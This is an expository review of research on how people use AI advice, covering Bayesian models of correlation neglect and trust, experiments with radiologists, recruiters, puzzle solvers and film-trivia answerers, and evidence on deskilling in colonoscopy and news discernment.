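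Since underreaction alone does not make people worse off, in the model the harm comes from neglecting evidence they share with the AI, which can move their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it. A radiologist who has seen the same X-ray puts the probability at 50%. If the AI usually gives 60% for images that look this bad to her, its 30% should lower her estimate. But if she compares the 30% with the 10% base rate, she will take it as evidence of illness. With b = 0.26, she will raise her estimate to about 59%.

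When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists reported higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it. Correct updating would have lowered their estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by how neglecting shared evidence should change a radiologist's estimate. The AI reduced the average deviation from the panel by 0.095, on a scale from 0 to 1, in cases where neglect should move her estimate in the right direction without going too far, and raised it by 0.042 where neglect should move her estimate in the wrong direction. The fitted model predicts a fall of 0.018 and a rise of 0.023, which are in the right directions but too small, especially the fall.

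The weight of 0.26 applies to all of the AI's evidence, including what the radiologist already has, so even a perfect reasoner would often give that evidence less than full weight. In two other versions of the model, radiologists allow for the shared evidence and the weight applies only to what is new. The weights in those versions are 0.25 and 0.53, which also implies that radiologists underweight the AI, but those versions fit the data much less well.

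Later research has mostly added detail about who benefits. According to Agarwal and colleagues, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. They report that a reanalysis of the data by Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain. Martin (2026) found larger gains among people with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy.

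### Awareness and trust

Kong and colleagues put both mistakes into one model of yes-or-no decisions. Awareness, α, is the fraction of the true overlap, λ, that a person perceives. She acts as if the overlap were αλ, so α = 0 is complete correlation neglect and α = 1 is a correct view. Trust, β, multiplies the weight she gives to the AI's evidence, so β = 1 means no discount and a value below 1 means distrust.

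The person has log odds ℓH from her own evidence, and the AI tells her its log odds, ℓA. If both answers are equally likely at the start, she says yes when wH·ℓH + wA·ℓA is positive. The weights are

wH = (τH − αλτA) / (τH − α²λ²τA)

wA = β × τH(1 − αλ) / (τH − α²λ²τA)

where τH and τA measure how informative each source is. Someone with no awareness gives her own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of β.

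In this model, someone whose trust, β, is below 1 treats the AI's figures as exaggerated. Trust is separate from beliefs about how accurate the AI is, because the figures already account for accuracy if the AI is right in 80% of the cases where it shows 80%. A less capable AI would show figures closer to 50%.

Only the ratio of the two weights affects which answer she gives. If she and the AI are equally capable, a perfect reasoner gives both sources the same weight, 1/(1 + λ). Someone who neglects the overlap gives both a weight of 1, so she reaches the same answers and is merely too confident in them. When the AI is weaker than she is, however, equal weights give it too much influence. Kong and colleagues' formulas imply that the best level of trust for a person with no awareness is

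β* = τH(1 − λ) / (τH − λτA)

This is below 1 if the AI is less capable than she is and above 1 if it is more capable. Distrust can therefore offset double counting, even though she doesn't know about the overlap.

The next table applies the model to a person with τH = 1, who is right 76.0% of the time on her own. The overlap is 0.8, and she is unaware of it.

| AI's capability, τA | AI alone | Person with AI, full trust (β = 1) | Person with AI, distrust (β = 1/3) |
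|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 75.6% | 76.1% |
| 0.25 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| 1.2 | 78.1% | 77.8% | 77.1% |

If a person fully trusts the AI, improving it from 0.1 to 0.25 makes her less accurate. A very weak AI gives probabilities close to 50%, which rarely change her answer. A more capable AI gives probabilities further from 50%, but most of the evidence behind them is evidence she already has, so she counts it twice. The AI's new information makes up for this double counting only when the AI improves further.

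Distrust protects her from the three weakest AIs but makes her less accurate with the other two. It also makes automation worthwhile at a lower level of AI capability. The AI does better alone once its capability passes about 1.16 with full trust, or about 1.09 with β = 1/3.

Kong and colleagues show that advice can harm someone with no awareness only if overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. This limit is 0.5 with full trust (β = 1), as in the cue model, and 0.83 when β is 1/3. If both answers are equally likely at the start and she has full trust, the formulas imply that double counting can lower her accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with deciding alone, though overtrust could lower it more.

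### Telling distrust from awareness

A person may give an AI little weight because she distrusts it or because she realizes that it repeats what she already knows, and her behaviour with one AI cannot show which. Kong and colleagues address this by giving people from the same population two AIs that overlap to different degrees with people's own evidence. People who notice the overlap will give less weight to the AI that repeats more of their evidence, while people who neglect it will give both the same weight.

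For example, suppose two AIs are as capable as the people they advise, with overlaps of 0.1 and 0.5. With full awareness, the weights on them should be 0.91β and 0.67β, where β is trust. The ratio of the weights is then 1.36, whatever the level of trust. With no awareness, both weights equal β and the ratio is 1. If researchers observe weights of 0.27 and 0.20, they can infer full awareness and trust of about 0.3. If they observe 0.3 for both, they can infer trust of 0.3 and no awareness. This works only if they know the size of each overlap and if trust is the same for both AIs.

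### The ChatBench estimates

Kong and colleagues apply the idea to the same records they used to estimate overlap, which come from ChatBench, an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2025). Each online worker answered a question alone, stated their confidence, and then answered again with help from an AI. The experimenters randomly assigned each worker to either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones are far more capable. The analysis uses 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, all from cases where the AI recommended a definite option.

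With an AI, the workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, a gain of 21 percentage points. Whether the workers added anything to the AI is a different question:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Simulated rule for choosing between the two answers | 87.7% | 78.1% |

GPT-4o did significantly better alone than workers did with its help, which puts it in the automation region. Workers finished with a wrong answer despite a correct recommendation from GPT-4o in 89 cases, and with the right answer despite a wrong recommendation in only 51. With Llama, the difference between 79.5% and 78.7% could easily be due to chance, so Kong and colleagues place it at the boundary between complementarity and automation.

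The workers seem to have treated the two AIs alike. Their chance of finishing with the right answer did not differ detectably between the models after controlling for whether the worker's first answer and the AI's recommendation were right. Workers improved more with GPT-4o mostly because it was right more often.

Kong and colleagues estimate trust at 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.32), meaning workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the rational weight. A second method gives 0.254. The rational weight is a demanding standard because the researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got the same question right over up to 50 attempts, while the workers saw a single conversation and had no record of those attempts. In about 62% of cases, the AI was right every time or wrong every time, which the researchers treated as a 99.5% or 0.5% chance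 of being right.

With trust of 0.285, a worker who has no view of her own treats a 99.5% chance as roughly 82%. That is close to the two models' overall accuracy, 88% and 79%, which would have been a reasonable guess for a worker who could not tell which questions the AI was likely to get right. Missing information may therefore explain much of the apparent distrust. It probably does not explain all of the distrust of GPT-4o, because workers followed that model in only 70% of disagreements and would have done better by always following it.

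The estimates of awareness are much less reliable. One method gives 0.315 and the other gives 1, which means full awareness. Kong and colleagues say that the data identify awareness only weakly, but the first method cannot separate awareness from overlap. It infers both from the workers' behaviour, and they appear in the formulas for the weights only as a product, αλ. Awareness of 0.315 with overlaps of 0.478 and 0.365 therefore fits exactly as well as awareness of 1 with overlaps of 0.151 and 0.115. The other method avoids this problem by measuring overlap separately, from how the accuracy of people and the AI varies across questions.

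Kong and colleagues reject complete neglect, partly because their equations fit 141 times worse when they set awareness to zero. But setting awareness to zero also removes overlap from the equations and leaves trust as the only adjustable number, so the fit was bound to get worse. ChatBench is also poorly suited to detecting double counting. Overlaps were about 0.1, so workers had little evidence to count twice. With trust of 0.285, double counting could make them do worse than they did alone only if overlap exceeded about 0.86.

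### What better trust could recover

To estimate how much accuracy workers lose by distrusting AI, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for cases in which a worker and her AI disagreed. The rule uses the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question to pick the answer more likely to be right. With GPT-4o, it follows the AI in 92% of disagreements and raises accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The rule is still slightly less accurate than always following GPT-4o, and it relies on the AI's record, which no worker had.

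With Llama, the same rule does 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only Llama's usual performance on that question. If so, some of what the model classifies as distrust was good judgement about particular answers, and encouraging the workers to trust Llama more could have made them less accurate.

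### What people say about AI and how they use it

Whether people say they prefer AI is a separate question from how much weight they give its advice. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Jackson Lu and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies of how people react to AI compared with humans. They found that people tend to prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than a human and that the decision does not need to be tailored to the individual, and otherwise tend to prefer the human. This pattern does not fit a general aversion to algorithms or a general enthusiasm for them.

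Such preferences, like questionnaire answers about trust, do not show how much weight people give to advice. In the survey at the end of the radiology experiment, only 16% of respondents thought the AI was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it was unlikely to be helpful in clinical practice. Yet Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule would give to independent evidence.

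## When advice replaces a person's own effort and doubt

In the radiology experiment, every participant had the X-ray, with or without the AI's estimate. In ordinary work, people also decide how long to study an image, whether to order another test, and whether to phone a referee. Advice can lead them to collect less evidence, so someone who correctly weighs all the evidence she has may still decide worse with advice than without it.

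### A tip that stops a better check

Suppose a recruiter has a pile of doubtful CVs, and half of the degrees listed on them are genuine. A correct decision about a degree is worth 10 to her and a wrong one is worth nothing. She can phone the university to check, which takes time and effort worth 1.8 to her. She learns whether the degree is genuine 90% of the time, and otherwise nobody answers.

Without advice, a call raises her chance of being right from 50% to 95%, which is worth 4.5, so she calls. If an AI tells her whether each degree is genuine, and its tips are right with probability q, a call helps only when the tip is wrong and the call settles the question. The call is then worth 10 × 0.9 × (1 − q), and she stops calling once q exceeds 80%.

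| Tips are right | Value of a call to her | Does she call? | Correct decisions | Her payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | 4.50 | Yes | 95% | 7.70 |
| 75% | 2.25 | Yes | 97.5% | 7.95 |
| 85% | 1.35 | No | 85% | 8.50 |
| 95% | 0.45 | No | 95% | 9.50 |
| 99% | 0.09 | No | 99% | 9.90 |

When the tips are right 85% of the time, she relies on them and stops making calls, so her error rate triples from 5% to 15%. If she used the tips and still made the calls, she would be right in 98.5% of cases, but the extra accuracy is worth less to her than the effort of calling. She would start calling again if a correct decision were worth 15 to her instead of 10.

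Whether this counts as harm depends on who suffers from the mistakes. If the recruiter works for herself and the figures include everything at stake, she is right to stop calling. But a candidate she wrongly rejects gains nothing from the time she saved. If she has an employer, the employer may not notice the time saved but will notice the bad hires.

The example adapts a model from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). In his version, a check always reveals the truth, so accuracy is perfect both when the AI is useless, because the person always checks, and when the AI never errs, but lower in between. He also shows that a person who underestimates the AI makes more accurate decisions in this model, because she keeps checking. In our example, a recruiter who believed the tips were right only 75% of the time, when they were actually right 85% of the time, would keep phoning universities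 and reach 98.5% accuracy, though she would be somewhat worse off.

### When advice can lower the quality of decisions

Chen and colleagues study the problem more generally. In their model, a person starts with a belief about the unknown fact and receives free advice from an AI. She updates her belief correctly, chooses what else to check, which takes effort, and then acts. She maximizes the payoff of her action minus the effort of checking. The researchers judge her by the payoff of the action alone, because outsiders often cannot observe her effort and do not bear it.

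The cost of a check is the amount of uncertainty it removes on average:

C = Φ(μ) − E[Φ(ν)]

Here μ is her belief before the check, ν is her belief after it, and Φ measures how uncertain a belief is. She can choose any check at this cost, from a quick glance to a full investigation. If Φ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, the cost is the mutual information between the check and the fact.

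Let G(μ) be the average payoff of a person's final action when she starts from belief μ and checks as much as she wants. Advice moves her from μ to one of several possible beliefs that average to μ. If the graph of G bends upwards everywhere, the average of G over those beliefs is at least G(μ), so no advice can make her decisions worse. Conversely, Chen and colleagues prove that if G bends downwards anywhere, some advice with only two possible messages makes her decisions worse from some starting belief.

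With only two possible states, such as sick and healthy, G never bends downwards. If she starts with a belief in the range where checking is worthwhile, she checks until her belief reaches one end of that range, so G is a straight line across it. Outside the range, G follows the payoff from acting at once, which bends upwards. Replacing part of an upward-bending curve with a straight line between two of its points creates no downward bend.

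Our recruiter faces only two possibilities, and the advice still makes her less accurate because a phone call has a fixed cost. If the cost depended on the uncertainty removed, as in the model of Chen and colleagues, it would fall as the tips improved. A belief of 50% has 1 bit of uncertainty and a belief of 85% has 0.61 bits, so a call that cost 1.8 without advice would cost about 1.1 with the 85% tips. The call would be worth 1.35, so she would still make it. A falling cost may be realistic for reading a document, because a confident reader can skim. But a biopsy costs the same however sure the doctor is, so the guarantee for two states does not cover many ordinary checks.

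With three states, advice can lead to worse decisions even under the flexible prices. In an example from Chen and colleagues, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 from treatment, 30% are low-risk and gain 1, and 60% have a condition that makes them lose 3 if treated. Without advice, the doctor investigates. Her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average, and the effort of checking reduces her payoff by 0.244. An AI then identifies every severe case without error. She treats those patients and neither investigates nor treats the rest. The average value of her decisions falls by 17.6% to 0.300, although her payoff after effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

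The loss falls on the low-risk patients. The paper's formulas imply that the doctor treats about 86% of the severe cases and 44% of the low-risk ones without advice, but all of the severe cases and none of the low-risk ones with the AI. Investigating patients was worthwhile without the AI because it might reveal either group. Once the AI has found the severe cases, the small gain from treating low-risk patients no longer justifies the work of telling them apart from patients whom treatment would hurt.

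Advice can also divert effort without stopping it. In a second example, a triage worker sorts cases into three serious categories and one routine category. A correct label is worth 30 for a serious case and 5 for a routine one. An AI message that a case is probably routine makes her consider that label, which she would otherwise have ignored, and put less effort into distinguishing the serious categories. The value of her decisions falls by about 0.6%. The two examples show that such harm is possible, but not how often it occurs. In the model, it cannot occur when every correct label is worth the same and Φ is entropy.

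Chen and colleagues prove that whenever harmful advice exists, advice can also be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. In the medical example, the AI could start by announcing severe cases only some of the time. When it announces them half the time, decisions are worth 0.332 per patient. They fall to their lowest value, 0.300, when it always announces them. The developers could then have it reveal each patient's exact state in a growing share of cases. Decisions would be as good as with no AI once it did this for about 21% of patients, and worth 0.600 once it did this for all of them. The theorem does not imply that real products improve along such a path.

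Making advice easier to interpret can do harm for the same reason. A doctor may ignore an AI's output if it takes too much work to read, and investigate the case herself. If a clearer display lets her understand the output at a glance, she may stop investigating.

### Why Blackwell's theorem still holds

By Blackwell's theorem, a more informative signal never hurts someone who uses it optimally. The recruiter's payoff, which accounts for the effort of her calls, does rise in every row of the table. The theorem does not guarantee that her decisions will be at least as accurate, because she is not maximizing accuracy alone.

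In the model of Chen and colleagues, advice can also lower the person's own payoff, though not when Φ is entropy. They construct a case with a different measure of uncertainty in which advice lowers both the quality of her decisions and her payoff after subtracting effort. This can happen because the effort a check takes depends on what she already believes, so free advice can make her next check take more effort. Blackwell's theorem assumes that getting a signal does not change the effort her other actions take.

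In all of these cases, people give the advice the right weight. The recruiter whose tips are correct 85% of the time is right to follow every one, given what else she knows. Someone who saw only her decisions might still conclude that she relies too much on the tips, and would need her phone records to learn that she had stopped making the calls.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI lowers effort by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job. They judged only the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. After 12 practice applications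 with feedback, the recruiters reviewed 32 without feedback for a bonus of up to $20.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85% AI were less accurate than those with the 75% AI. The share of correct decisions does not support this, since the two groups differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). The conclusion depends on a second measure, a scale from 1 to 10 that also gives credit for being confident when right. On that scale, recruiters with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.06.

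The evidence on effort is stronger but does not quite fit the title. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds longer. The weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, rather than the better one making them work less than they would have alone. It is unclear whether the extra time went into collecting evidence, because recruiters had to click to open each section of an application and the number of clicks did not differ detectably between the groups.

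Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. To follow 53% of the weaker AI's recommendations and still be right 75% of the time, recruiters must have rejected roughly 95% of its wrong recommendations. That would be remarkable for people who were right only 72% of the time when working alone.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording may have caused part of the effect. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also notes that the 85% AI alone was more accurate than the recruiters who worked with it, on average. As a group, they would have been about 10 percentage points more accurate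 if they had followed every recommendation, which makes them an odd example of over-reliance on AI.

The HBS AI Institute still cites the 2022 working paper in *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* and calls the results "clear and striking." Chen and colleagues cite later evidence that AI predictions can crowd out human effort, so this experiment is not the only support for the general idea.

### Cognitive surrender

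In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) study people who can ask a chatbot for the answer. They distinguish cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole.

The three experiments had 1,372 participants, who answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and many people wrongly say the ball costs 10 cents. The survey included a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which participants could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, with a short justification.

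In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice in 92.7% of cases and wrong advice in 79.8%. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Average confidence was 77% among people with access and 65% among those without.

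The figure of 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, but participants asked for advice on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, its wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one about 27% of the time. In most of the other cases where people followed wrong advice, they would probably have given the tempting wrong answer anyway.

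The chatbot also helped on average, even though it was wrong about half the time. Participants' accuracy was 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which averages to about 51%, compared with 45.8% without it. If people responded the same way regardless of a chatbot's reliability, access would improve their accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Participants had no warning that this chatbot had instructions to mislead them, and GPT-4o would normally have been much more reliable. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

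The experiments do not show how closely people examined the advice. A participant who read the chatbot's justification carefully and found it convincing would produce the same data as one who copied the answer. People's confidence is better evidence of a problem. In the third experiment, which asked how confident they were in each answer separately, people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

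That experiment also tested whether people would do better if given a reason to be careful. Some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice in 42.3% of cases, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The same people got both the money and the feedback, so we cannot tell which was responsible. Feedback would have revealed that the chatbot was unreliable, which the other participants could learn only by catching its mistakes.

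These participants also did much better on the one puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot. They got it right 64.2% of the time, almost the same as the 63.3% they scored on puzzles where the chatbot was available. A chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore added nothing on average for people who were already trying hard, while the unpaid group gained about 7 points from it. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy by similar amounts with and without the chatbot, and hardly changed how often people consulted it.

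### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who lacks the evidence to answer can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how AI advice affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any of them unanswered.

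The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. They wanted wrong answers because, if the AI had been reliable, a fall in "I don't know" answers might only have shown that people were sensibly following good advice.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of questions without the AI and 6% with it. The AI had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the share of questions declined fell from 44% to 3%. Across the experiments, among people with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with the AI. Average confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

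The fall in correct answers shows that the AI did more than lead people to answer questions they would have left unanswered. Some people who would have answered correctly gave a wrong answer instead. It made no difference whether people had to ask for the advice. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the share of unanswered questions still fell from 35% to 1%.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results of the third study, in which a reminder of these payments appeared with every question.

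| | Declined to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% |

The payments made people with the AI more accurate and a little more willing to decline. They also asked for its advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. This fits the models of costly effort, in which people check more when mistakes cost them more. However, Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere. The researchers had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payments on declining, but none of the three experiments supported this. Based on the figures in the table, someone with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without it.

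Participants with the AI did not know that they were losing money. Under these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure. In the second study, people with both the AI and the payments were 73.5% confident on average, so by their own estimates they were right to answer, and their mistake was to believe the AI. People without the AI were not especially cautious either, answering 79% of the questions although their average confidence was only 37.7%.

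Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot reflect sensible delegation, since the AI was usually wrong. This is true if we judge delegation by its results, but nobody had told the participants that the AI was unreliable, and they got no feedback that would have shown it. Whether they delegated sensibly given what they could have known depends largely on how far they should have expected a chatbot to know the colour of a uniform. That expectation was not absurd, since GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered correctly when the researchers tried the questions on them, though all three got the hardest question wrong.

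The experiments therefore measure how people respond to bad advice they have no particular reason to suspect. They cannot show the net effect of ordinary use, because none included an AI that was usually right. If the AI were usually right, a similar fall in "I don't know" answers could mean that people were answering more questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the fall would be as large with such an AI.

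### Can people both follow advice heavily and underweight it?

Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with older research on human advisers, in which people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's. Studies of AI advice have produced a similar contrast:

| Participants | Own answer first? | Quality of the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
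| Radiologists | In some groups | Better than most of them alone | Gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of full weight |
| ChatBench workers | Yes | Right 79% or 88% of the time | Gave it a little over a quarter of full weight |
| Dell'Acqua's recruiters | No | Right 75% or 85% of the time | Followed 53% or 74% of recommendations |
| Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers | No | Wrong about half the time | Followed 93% of right and 80% of wrong advice they asked for |
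| Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions | No | Almost always wrong | Declined to answer only 1% to 8% of the time |

Part of the contrast comes from what researchers measure. A person can move her estimate of a house price a third of the way towards the AI's, but when the answer is a category, such as a colour, she must either adopt the AI's answer or not. Suppose an AI is 95% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and she gives its evidence a quarter of the proper weight. If she has no view of her own, she will end up about 68% sure, so she will adopt the AI's answer every time despite severely underweighting its advice. The ChatBench workers followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements even though their estimated trust in it was low.

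The tasks also gave people different amounts of evidence of their own. A radiologist has years of training and an X-ray to compare with the AI's estimate. Few people remember what vehicle a character drove in an Italian comedy, and in the reasoning puzzles many people's first thought agreed with the wrong advice. Asking for a first answer also makes people form a view before they see the advice, which may make them more reluctant to abandon that view. Shaw and Nave's percentages cover only the cases in which people chose to ask for help. Across all puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it and followed its advice about 42% of the time. The choice to ask for help cannot explain the film results, since people stopped answering "I don't know" just as readily when the advice appeared unasked.

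The more reliable advice is, the more weight it deserves. Someone who follows 80% of an AI's recommendations, whatever their quality, relies on it too little if it is right 99% of the time and too much if it is right 10% of the time. Experimenters will therefore tend to find that such a person underweights advice from a good AI and surrenders to a bad one. People are somewhat more sensitive to quality than this. The recruiters followed the better AI more often, and the puzzle solvers rejected wrong advice more often than right advice. But both groups adjusted too little, as people did when judging the strength of simple signals in the laboratory.

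To find out how much of the disagreement each difference explains, researchers would have to vary the AI's reliability within one task, ask some participants for a first answer and a probability, and record what everyone looks up. Without that record, they could not distinguish a person who trusts the advice too much from one who has sensibly decided that checking is not worth the time.

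## Effects on skill and shared knowledge over time

AI advice that improves a decision today can make later decisions worse. A recruiter who skips a phone call because an AI has given her a tip misses what she would have learned about that candidate. If she skips calls for months, she may also get worse at judging candidates herself, and she will have less to teach her colleagues.

### Why advice looks better as skill declines

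Suppose an estate agent and her AI have entirely separate evidence about house prices, and she combines the two correctly. We again measure prices in units of $100,000, and the town average, her evidence and the AI's evidence each have a precision of 1. After a year of relying on the AI, she is out of practice, and the precision of her own evidence has fallen to 0.5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
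| Her expected loss alone | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Her expected loss with the AI | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Marginal value of the advice | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Best weight on the AI's figure | 33% | 40% |

An evaluator who compares her results with and without the AI will find that its advice has become 60% more valuable, even though her estimates with it have become less accurate. The AI's errors also affect her estimates more. If a fault makes the AI's figure $100,000 too high, her estimate rises by $40,000 instead of $33,000. She is right to give the AI that much weight because she has less evidence of her own.

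She is still better off than before she had the AI, when her loss was 0.50. If her evidence is separate from the AI's and she weights both correctly, she ends up worse off only when she loses more precision than the AI adds. For example, an AI with a precision of 0.3 would leave her with a loss of 0.56.

### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

During a colonoscopy, AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomized trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate (the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma) by 20%, mainly by finding more very small growths.

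*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) examines how 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association between AI exposure and lower detection remained after statistical adjustment for other factors.

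After the AI arrived, the centres chose at random which colonoscopies would use it, according to The Hospitalist, so doctors were not just saving it for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas. But the study is observational and compares two periods, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the season, a longer trend or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall. A comparison with similar doctors who worked without AI throughout the same months would have been useful.

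Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention. Budzyń and colleagues suggest, in a passage quoted by Scientific American, that constant exposure to AI can leave doctors less motivated and focused when they work without it. Attention might return within days if a hospital removed the AI, while lost skill would probably take longer to rebuild. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told the magazine that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

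If the effect is real, it could also distort later trials. Suppose the AI raises detection by 20% from the lower rate of 22.4%. Doctors using it would then find adenomas in about 27% of colonoscopies, fewer than before they had any AI, yet a trial started then would measure a clear benefit. This calculation combines figures from different studies and assumes that doctors who miss more with the AI off also miss more with it on, which nobody has shown.

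### Spotting fabricated news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab (2025) followed 67 people through three online sessions over four weeks. They had recruited 105 people, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fabricated. They discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items without the chatbot.

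Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. This gain is probably larger than people would get in ordinary use, because the researchers removed the 6 of 55 items that the chatbot misclassified.

Without the chatbot, the results depend on when participants took the test:

| Accuracy without the chatbot | Change from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| On new items, just after using the chatbot | Fell by 15.3 points (p < 0.001) |
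| At the start of the session | Fell by 6.8 points (p = 0.127) |

The 15-point fall is measured from a test that people took after their first conversations with the chatbot. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons, 2026), an article on MIT's news site, wrongly describes it as a decline from before the study. Rani and colleagues regard the test at the start of each session as the cleaner measure of what people learned. The confidence interval for the change on that test runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the data are compatible with a serious loss of skill and with none.

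The larger fall came almost entirely from fabricated items. It may reflect tiredness or a short-lived habit of leaving the work to the chatbot. It may also have nothing to do with AI, since people who did the same task for a month without a chatbot might also have lost interest by the third session, and the study had no such group for comparison.

The researchers also sorted participants by their written comments and classed 21% as "dependency developers", who had become more passive. These categories are shaky, since the paper quotes one participant's remark as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism.

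### Studies that found learning or no loss

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, gave 132 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. Everyone worked alone at first. For the next 20 minutes, some could ask an AI for help, with a small point deduction for asking, while the others continued without it. The AI was always right and revealed the positions of either one object or three. Everyone then worked alone again.

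People with the more informative AI solved puzzles faster while they had it, and afterwards did about as well as people who had never had an AI. Those with the less informative AI gained nothing while using it and did somewhat worse afterwards, though the evidence that they did worse is weak (p = 0.08).

The average combines heavy and light users, whose results differed. Heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles, later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for non-users who had started at a similar level. The heavy users also took about 50% longer. Light users did at least as well as similar non-users. But participants chose how often to ask, so heavy users may have been less motivated or slower to learn from the start. The experiment also lasted about an hour, which is too short to show what happens over months of work.

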